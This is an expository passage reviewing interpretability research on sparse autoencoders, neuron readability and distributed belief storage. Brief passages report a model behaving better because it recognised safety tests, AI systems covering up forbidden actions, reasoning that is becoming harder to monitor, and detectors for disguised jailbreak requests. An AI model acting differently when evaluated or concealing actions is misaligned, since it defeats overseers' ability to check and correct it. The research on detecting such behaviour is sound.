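In the example with three features, suppose the dictionary contains the three correct directions, the offsets are zero and *k* is 1. The activation (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.9 for A, −0.36 for B and −0.54 for C. The rule keeps only the score for A, and the decoder returns (0.9, 0). The squared error is 0.01, about 1 per cent of the squared length of the activation.

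This procedure takes no account of meaning. A researcher labels each entry afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. When there are thousands or millions of entries, researchers give this job to a language model. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) have the model write a description from examples, then score it by how well the description predicts where the entry will be active in other text. This tests decoding and, to a degree, generality, but provides no evidence about what the network does with the direction.

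Researchers call the entries features. Calling them entries is less confusing, because it is disputed whether each one corresponds to a feature of the network.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known success is *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024 by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active at any token.

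One entry in the largest dictionary responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, even though the dictionary's training data contained only text. This is good evidence that the label applies generally. To test the entry further, the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal value while the model ran. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, instead of its usual answer that it was an AI and had none. For about a day, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with this change, and it brought up the bridge in conversations on almost any subject.

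The behaviour changed in line with the label, which would be very unlikely if the direction were meaningless. The experiment shows that the rest of the network can respond to this direction as "Golden Gate Bridge". But it used a value ten times the normal maximum, so separate evidence is needed to show what the direction does at normal strength, such as in an ordinary sentence about San Francisco.

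A famous bridge is also an easy case because it has a name and clear boundaries. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how many labels that seemed precise became vaguer on closer inspection. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no logical connection to God.

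### What the dictionary leaves out

The Sonnet dictionaries accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. During steering, the researchers added the unexplained part back unchanged so that it wasn't lost. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found entries for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. About 65 per cent of that dictionary's entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

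Replacing a model's activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token, is a better test of how much behaviour the dictionary misses than the percentage of variance it explains. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that making this replacement at a single layer usually reduces a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. OpenAI put the figure at about a tenth for a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. Tracing a circuit through several layers would require a dictionary at each, and the loss in performance could accumulate.

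Bushnaq thinks the usual way of reporting results hides this. Many papers compare the damage done by the dictionary with the damage done by deleting the activation. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, deletion raises it to 12 and the dictionary raises it to 2.5. The dictionary has then "recovered" 95 per cent of the loss, but an increase of 0.5 at this level can undo most of the benefit of a very expensive training run.

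Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on GPT-4, broadly agreed with him. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also led the study of modular addition, replied that converting losses into computing power is hard in practice, and guessed that the dictionaries could be useful anyway. Both replies are reasonable, but neither gives a reason to think the gap is smaller.

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark tested whether the remainder consists of rarer features that a larger dictionary would include. They examined what dictionaries failed to reconstruct in Google's Gemma 2 models. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of the variation in its size. Larger dictionaries mostly did badly on the same passages as smaller ones.

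The predictable half might well contain features that the dictionary has yet to learn. The other half seems different, because it showed fewer signs of missing features and new dictionaries trained on it did worse. It also accounted for a proportionate share of the damage to the model's predictions, so it is not harmless noise. Two attempts to shrink it had limited success. These results are a good reason to doubt that more entries of the same kind will be enough, though they don't prove that the remainder is unreadable.

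### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary also divides some entries into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 entries had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 entries had three, one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one mainly for base64 that encodes readable text.

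Splitting may be harmless, just as an atlas can have maps of both Europe and France. The third base64 entry even led the researchers to a distinction they had not thought of. But splitting makes it hard to say how many features a network has, or which size of dictionary lists them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues added to the difficulty in 2025 by training a second sparse autoencoder on the entries of a first. An entry for Einstein broke up into parts that they read as scientist, Germany and famous person. If "Einstein" is a compound, it can hardly be a basic element of the model's thinking, yet larger dictionaries produce more entries like it.

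A more serious fault is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described in 2024 in *A is for Absorption*, a study of how models represent the first letters of words. They found an entry that appeared to mean "starts with S" and was active on most words that do, but not on "short". A separate entry for "short" encoded that word's first letter instead.

The sparsity rule encourages the general entry for words starting with S to miss particular words. A dictionary with separate entries for the word "short" and for its first letter needs two active entries to describe "short". If the entry for "short" also includes the S direction, one active entry gives an equally good reconstruction, and the dictionary can use the other slot for something else. The loss therefore falls when the general entry stops activating on "short". Someone who used the S entry to monitor a model would see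 a clear label and plenty of confirming examples, but no warning when the entry missed particular words. If the entry were for deception instead of the letter S, those misses could be dangerous.

Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity would not solve the problem. More data does not reliably help either. When Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, those trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on the most. A more promising remedy is the Matryoshka design, named after the nested dolls, in which the first few entries must reconstruct the activation on their own before later ones add detail. This reduces absorption by making general entries less likely to stay inactive when a specific entry also applies, but it builds in an assumption about how general and specific features are related.

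### Readable entries from an untrained network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether dictionary entries need to reflect anything the model learned. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models of various sizes with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. In many settings, the resulting entries scored about as highly on automatic labelling as entries from the trained models, and the usual measures of reconstruction were also similar.

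A random network scrambles its input but still produces different activations for different words. Because text also has structure of its own, a dictionary can find an entry that is active on a particular word even if the network has learned nothing about that word. Similarly, in the previous section, a flexible map found an algorithm in untrained Pythia models.

One reply is that trained and random networks yield different kinds of entries. When Anthropic ran a similar check on its one-layer model in 2023, many of the entries from random weights responded to a single token, and others to seemingly arbitrary parts of broad categories such as computer code. An entry that responds to a bridge in English, in Japanese and in photographs would be very hard to obtain from random weights. Heap and colleagues therefore recommended measuring how abstract the entries are and routinely comparing them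 with those from a random network. Their finding does not discredit the Golden Gate Bridge entry, but it does mean that a high average readability score, which many papers had offered as their main evidence, shows little about what a model has learned.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and changing them can change the dictionary it learns. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, varying only the random seed for the starting weights. The dictionaries shared 30 per cent of their entries. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of the features a model uses.

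In November 2026, Lim and colleagues tested which dictionary entries reappear when training is repeated with a different random seed. They trained three dictionaries on Pythia-70m for each of three sparsity settings and counted an entry as stable if both of the other dictionaries contained a direction within about 45 degrees of it. Unrelated directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a match this close is unlikely to be chance. After a billion tokens, about 64 per cent of entries were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56 per cent with 128, and only 3 per cent with 256. Many entries in the last group were hardly ever active, but even among the others only about 16 per cent were stable.

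Stable entries also behaved alike across dictionaries. The strengths of matched pairs across the test text had a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates were essentially unrelated. Entries with many close neighbours were more likely to recur, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated ones to do so. Six statistics from a single dictionary, including this crowding, could rank a random stable entry above a random unstable one 87 per cent of the time, so researchers can judge which entries to distrust without training more dictionaries. The 64 per cent figure may be too high, however, because all the dictionaries saw the same data in the same order, which probably made them easier to match.

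Ghosh and colleagues had found a month earlier that the amount of training data also affects which entries a dictionary contains. They compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens and, as with the exclusive-or network, a good fit did not single out one explanation. For one design on Gemma 2, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its entries had a close one-to-one match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

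They also prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually match one trained on all of it, if there is a single best dictionary (ignoring the order of its entries) and training finds it. Paulo and Belrose's result has made it very doubtful that real language models meet these conditions.

In a 2026 study that both of these papers discuss, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and fall into groups. Each group spans a small subspace, such as a plane, which recurs from one dictionary to the next, although the axes within it differ. On this account, the unstable entries reflect something stable in the network that is larger than a single direction.

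### Weekdays and line breaks

Some of the clearest examples of larger units are curves. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, first published in 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The models' activations for the seven days lie roughly on a circle, in order, with Sunday next to Monday. The months form another circle.

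A circle suits the days of the week because a straight line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. On the circle, each day is about 51 degrees from the next, so "two days later" is a turn of about 103 degrees from any day. Like the clock in modular addition, the circle needs two coordinates. With Monday at zero degrees, Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62, and only the second distinguishes them. Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible, meaning roughly that it cannot be separated into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

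The researchers found the circles using sparse autoencoders. A dictionary spreads a circle across several entries, each covering a different stretch of it, so they grouped entries with similar directions and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. They then changed a day's position on the circle to that of another day. The models' answers tended to change to match, so the models use the circle, at least for these questions.

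*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in October 2025 by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a more elaborate case. (A manifold is a curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions.) The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model must track how many characters the line already contains, but its input consists of tokens of varying length and doesn't include the count.

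The model represents the count as a position along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take a hundred dimensions or more, while a short straight line would crowd neighbouring counts together until the network could hardly distinguish them. The curve keeps nearby counts distinct in few dimensions. The model represents the line's width on a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two line up when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the end of the line is near. The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. When the researchers altered the count in the activations, the predicted line breaks changed accordingly.

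A dictionary also gave a workable description here. About ten entries covered the curve, each active over its own range of counts and overlapping with its neighbours. The description is accurate, but it turns the comparison between count and width into a long list of connections between pairs of entries and misses the simpler geometric account, in which the comparison is a single rotation.

The network may still break down into readable parts, since the circle and the counting curve are among the most readable parts found in a language model. But they are evidence against the idea that every part must be a single direction with an on-off label, and they suggest one reason why dictionaries split features and differ in their axes.

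### Dictionaries against simple probes

Even an imperfect dictionary might be the best tool for a practical job. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in early 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They expected a detector built from a few readable entries to rely on the concept of harmful intent rather than on coincidental patterns in the training data, and therefore to work better on unfamiliar requests.

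Detectors built from dictionary entries generally did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations, which was nearly perfect even on requests unlike those in its training set. A detector that used one entry could not fit the training examples well. One that used about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed about half the gap with the linear probe. The same year, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also found, using 113 datasets, that adding dictionary-based probes to a set of standard methods brought no consistent benefit.

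The comparison is somewhat unfair to the dictionary, which has to cover every possible question without labels, while the probe is trained on labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. But labelled examples are available for most monitoring, since someone who wants to catch harmful requests can usually collect some. The result also supports the case for readable directions. A linear probe is a single direction, and its success shows that the model's activations carry harmful intent in a simple, general form, which the dictionary failed to isolate.

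### Two teams change course

The DeepMind researchers cut back their work on sparse autoencoders, and on 1 December 2025 they announced a broader change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that the team has stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and will work on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team will measure progress on proxy tasks, objective tests on current models that stand in for the eventual goal. Nanda and colleagues recommend trying simple methods such as prompting, probing and steering first, and developing complicated ones only when those fail.

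The team's reasons are partly that AI has advanced quickly enough for researchers to study safety problems directly in real models, and partly to do with its own field. The team spent much of 2024 improving how well dictionaries reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In hindsight it learned little from this, because nobody knew what level of error would be good enough or what reducing the error would make possible. It learned much more from the practical tests, including the one on harmful requests.

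The leading example in the written account of pragmatic interpretability comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on a set of safety tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concludes that simple steering had done better than more complex methods. The written account adds that dictionaries had not beaten simple steering despite years of effort.

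*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends dictionaries for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as whether a model represents a person as someone it has information about. Auditors have also used them to extract a hidden goal. The paper says that complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, but does not claim that it is impossible. Nanda was more pessimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin, where he described the field's most ambitious vision as probably dead.

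One commenter on the announcement objected that important discoveries rarely come from this sort of planning, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be useful for. The authors accept that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they think too many already do. They and the commenter disagree about how to divide effort when time may be short, which can't be settled by measuring a dictionary.

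Anthropic's team moved in the same direction over the following year. In June 2026 it was still using sparse autoencoders to investigate worrying behaviour, but its *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports two practical problems. A dictionary lists active entries separately for each token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations to interpret. Many of these activations also concern syntax or word choice.

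A group in the company's fellowship programme averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the dictionary. In one test, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. The strongest entries in the ordinary dictionary were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the averaged one was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the averaged entries as a description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. However, it could pick out the right turn from ten only 74 per cent of the time using the averaged entries, compared with 95 per cent using the ordinary ones. The averaged entries give an auditor a useful summary of a stretch of conversation, but they reveal little about the steps by which the model produced it.

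In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

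Reading what models write may no longer be enough to understand their behaviour. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write out less of their reasoning, someone has to inspect their activations to follow it. Activations also matter for investigating incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did, and they cannot wait for a complete theory of neural networks.

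These reasons concern urgency and would apply even if the decomposition of networks were going well. DeepMind's reasons include disappointing results, so they are stronger evidence, but the results cover one family of methods, judged mostly on tasks where the researchers already knew what they were looking for. The methods that did better were themselves interventions on directions with readable labels. An engineer can find and use one such direction without knowing anything about the rest of the network.

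The experiments are more relevant than the announcements to whether a whole language model could be broken down into readable parts. Absorption results from the training objective and would occur even if the model's features were perfectly clean. The curves are real structure that the dictionaries represent clumsily. The unexplained remainder is the strongest evidence against a full decomposition, because it affects what the model does and has not gone away as dictionaries have grown. It might consist of more curves, or of computation that has no short description in human terms, and nobody yet knows how much of it is each.

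## Whether single neurons are readable after all

Researchers began training dictionaries because single neurons seemed unreadable. Nick Cammarata now thinks this judgment was wrong. In the essay mentioned above, published on 15 October 2026, he claims that most neurons in current models have one main job that a person can name. If so, researchers could study the neurons directly, and absorption and unstable dictionary entries would matter much less. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, calls the claim a working hypothesis. The claim attracted attention partly because he had helped establish the opposite view while at OpenAI.

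### The cat and car neuron

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. Its neuron 4e:55 became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron after a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Cammarata and others described it as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". The example was memorable because cats and cars are so different.

The same paper described a circuit that seemed to explain such mixtures. A car detector in the model appeared to feed into a set of dog-detecting neurons. The researchers concluded that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later layers could recover it from the combination, which they called superposition. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explained dictionaries to general readers, using the cat and car neuron as its example of why they were needed.

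Cammarata now rejects both pieces of evidence. He says that nothing in the network recovers "car" from the dog neurons, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the right shape. He also looked again at the familiar grid of images for 4e:55 and suggested that they all show a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to a cat's face but not to a dobermann's.

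The pool table and the dobermann are better evidence for the V shape than the cats and cars, because a label invented to cover cats and cars will fit them. The cat legs in the original description are a less obvious fit. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata spotted the V in about five seconds, after thousands of hours with the model. The pattern may always have been obvious, or it may just be easy to think of something that any two pictures share. On 30 October he revised the essay to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common. This is a weaker claim than that the neuron simply detects Vs.

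### How a neuron acquires several jobs

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends during training from what it already detects to something related, and then from there to something else. His example from a language model is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would see no connection between "iy" and "do it yourself".

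Under superposition, things share a neuron only because they seldom interfere with each other. Many other groupings would have worked about as well, so the grouping reveals almost nothing about the network. Under recursive generalization, the grouping shows which things the network treats as similar.

The best evidence for Cammarata's account comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, single neurons in the smallest versions should have responded to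 unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader categories, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

This is consistent with the experiments on toy models in the previous section. The features in the main toy experiments were independent of one another by design, so the networks had no similarities to exploit, whereas photographs are full of them. It is an open question whether language is similar enough to photographs in this respect, because language contains a vast number of rare names and facts, and superposition works best for rare features.

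### The audits

Cammarata's evidence for language models is a set of audits in which he and his colleagues estimated how many jobs each neuron has. In many recent models a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The researchers called each sign a pole and counted the poles separately. This is reasonable, because the two signs push the rest of the network in opposite directions. But it makes the count more lenient, since a neuron with one job for each sign counts as two poles with one job each.

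| Audit | Model | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% of neurons interpretable on the most generous measure |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, 500 neurons chosen at random | about 70% with one main meaning |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | about 90% of poles with one main job, about 7% with two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

The table's figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. In the 2023 project, which Cammarata started, GPT-4 labelled the neurons much as language models now label dictionary entries, and a neuron counted as interpretable if its description predicted its activations closely enough. The 2026 audits tested whether a neuron has one main job, which is an easier standard to meet because one can see that a neuron is about ships without being able to predict how strongly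 it will respond to each word.

Both figures are for GPT-2 XL, so improvements in the models cannot explain the difference between 1.7 and 70 per cent. Sampling error cannot explain it either, because with a sample of 500 neurons, chance would move the estimate by only about 4 points either way. The difference must come from better tools, a looser standard or both, but it is impossible to tell from the two percentages alone how much each contributed.

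How many neurons seem readable depends partly on the tools used to audit them. Cammarata, who worked with AI systems on the audits, describes a *Titanic* neuron that seemed to have several unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it examined only the preceding text. The result also depends on whether weak activations count. The same neuron's strongest activations concern the *Titanic*, while weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines, so an auditor who looks only at the strongest would count one meaning, and one who includes the weak ones might count three. Cammarata acknowledges this and regards the percentages as a rough guide. Considering only strong activations, he estimates that about 97 per cent of the neurons in the smaller sets he has examined closely are not arbitrary mixtures.

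### Predicting a neuron from its description

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaced some of these judgements with measurements. Goodfire published it on 10 November, and Cammarata was one of its authors. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts.

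AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "ships" is enough to tell a passage about the *Titanic* from a random one. A harder test deleted a neuron's activations, which made the model's predictions worse, and replaced them with activations guessed from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the guesses repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. New text written from the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the descriptions are meaningful.

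This evidence covers only strong activations, so it matters whether the weak ones can be ignored. When Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the entries of sparse autoencoders, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring these dictionaries to neurons.

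The 2.9 per cent figure came from one model, and the experiment left intact an additional expert that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, finding how many neurons each needs per token to stay within the same rise in loss. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the Goodfire model, the share is 12 per cent when the additional expert is included and all the active neurons are ranked together.

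Neurons inside an expert may also look more selective than they are, because if the router sends that expert only certain kinds of token, its neurons will look selective whatever they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. No one has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

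### What counts as one meaning

Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes Nanda as calling the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Leo Gao's view is known only second-hand. A commenter quoted by thezvi lists him among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was fine and the excitement excessive.

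The "iy" neuron illustrates Nanda's complaint. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" is sensible, but the two have nothing in common, and a chain of sensible steps can connect almost any two things. Cammarata replies that it matters little where one draws the line. He cares about why things share a neuron, and he would treat a neuron with two or three related meanings as one unit with a small group of meanings.

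He also argues that people often call a neuron polysemantic because they have not yet found the right explanation. In one large model he found a neuron that was active on the letters "pr", on web addresses containing base64 and on some Bengali, and thought he had at last found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". The example is a good warning against giving up early, but as a general defence it makes the theory very hard to refute, because one can always say that a neuron that seems mixed has an explanation nobody has thought of yet.

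Tigges and colleagues have a better answer. They trace which parts of the network activate a neuron on each occasion and which parts use its output, then group the occasions into modes on that basis rather than by whether the inputs seem similar to a person. They find that most neurons have one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, which is a more modest and more defensible position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

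Researchers can also count a neuron's meanings by looking at its output. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so it always pushes along the same line. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines these contributions. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix hacking with the New Testament, but its output promotes the word "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

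Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This independently supports Cammarata, although a neuron that never adds two unrelated concepts at once could still add different concepts on different occasions.

### Labelled parts and the whole network

Nanda also worries that an accurate label for every neuron would not guarantee a complete picture. According to the Hindustan Times, he imagines that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, but anyone monitoring them would see nothing alarming.

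Cammarata expects understanding of a network to accumulate as it does in a crossword, where each answer limits what the neighbouring ones can be. He thinks mapping everything may be easier than searching for deception alone, because deception is probably built from smaller parts that researchers would have to discover before they could recognise it. The number of neurons is less of an obstacle if AI agents do the reading. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, and a person who spent one second on each would take more than three days.

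Others doubt that labelling neurons brings researchers much closer to understanding a whole network. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings. Neurons are also only part of a language model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says he expects that attention and the residual stream will each need different tools.

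The single neuron is also not always the best unit. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) describes a method for finding groups of neurons that are active together, and reports that these groups steered three families of language models better than dictionary entries did. An earlier study of the image model AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared the most important neurons with the directions along which the activations vary most. The directions gave a more complete account of the network, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute this result to poor learning in early architectures. Testing that explanation would require repeating the comparison on a modern network.

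In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in practical use, selecting them by their descriptions and effects without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. So the descriptions predict what interventions will do, at least for the neurons chosen.

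Labels based on ordinary text may also fail in unfamiliar situations, even if they are accurate for ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that people wanted interpretability largely to anticipate behaviour that nobody had seen before.

### A test between the two accounts

Language models would still have superposition even if their neurons were readable. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. Unless the neurons are extremely repetitive, the residual stream must therefore hold many more meanings than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. Cammarata's hypothesis is about what shares a neuron, so testing it requires examining neurons rather than the residual stream.

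One could train the same language model several times from different random weights and record which meanings share a neuron in each run. If superposition causes the sharing, the combinations should be largely accidental. For example, "do it yourself" might share a neuron with "iy" in one run and with Portuguese football in the next. If recursive generalization causes it, related meanings should keep sharing neurons across runs, and snapshots from training should show each new meaning developing from an earlier one.

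Someone would still have to decide which partners are related, and people are good at finding connections. The judges should therefore also see fake neurons, each made by combining the passages that activate two random real neurons. They shouldn't know which neurons are fake. If they found one main job in 90 per cent of the real neurons and 20 per cent of the fakes, Nanda's complaint about a loose standard would be much weaker. If they found a main job in 85 per cent of the fakes, the audits would provide very little evidence about neural networks. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check the 90 per cent figure, but has not yet published the results.

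## Whether facts are stored as separate beliefs

If a network stores its beliefs separately, someone could find the belief that Denver is in Colorado and remove it. Even a complete and correct set of neuron labels, including one for "Colorado", would not show whether a network does this. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some networks do not store beliefs separately. They also concluded that if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs.

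### Sixteen propositions in one network

Their example, Network A, has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true and six false. They encoded each proposition as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111, and "Cats have fur" has a different first half but the same second half. An output near 1 means "true" and an output near 0 means "false". They trained the network until every true proposition scored above 0.9 and every false one below 0.1. It then also correctly classified two propositions outside its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

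Network A has only 73 weights and offsets, and many of them contribute to every answer. None is specific to the proposition "Dogs have fur". The researchers contrast this with older models of memory in which each proposition has its own node and adding a proposition means adding a node. To make the contrast clearer, they trained a matching network, Network B, on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from Network A's, but no particular difference represented the new proposition.

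This comparison is weaker than it looks because two networks can learn the same facts and still differ throughout, as with the networks that do clock arithmetic. Changing one fact in a single network and seeing what else changes would be more informative, but nobody could do this well in 1990.

### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and his co-authors hold that the everyday notion of belief makes three demands, which they call propositional modularity.

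Beliefs must be functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one without the others changing. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs must also be semantically interpretable, meaning that each has a content and that psychological generalisations depend on that content. One such generalisation is that people who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that a dog is nearby.

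Finally, beliefs must play a causal role individually. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. He also knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and common sense assumes that one of these three explanations is correct.

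The argument then runs as follows:

1. Anything that counts as a belief is propositionally modular.
2. A network like A stores all its propositions together in the same weights, so it has no propositionally modular states.
3. Such a network therefore contains no beliefs.
4. If human memory works in the same way, people have no beliefs either.

The researchers defend only the conditional. They take no position on whether human memory does work this way.

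Ramsey and colleagues reject the objection that each belief is the distinct pattern of activation that the hidden units take on for a proposition. They argue that a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas a pattern of activation exists only while the network processes the relevant input. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but they see no way for one such disposition to take effect while another does not. Their argument matters for interpretability because most interpretability methods read activations.

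### Which premise the replies deny

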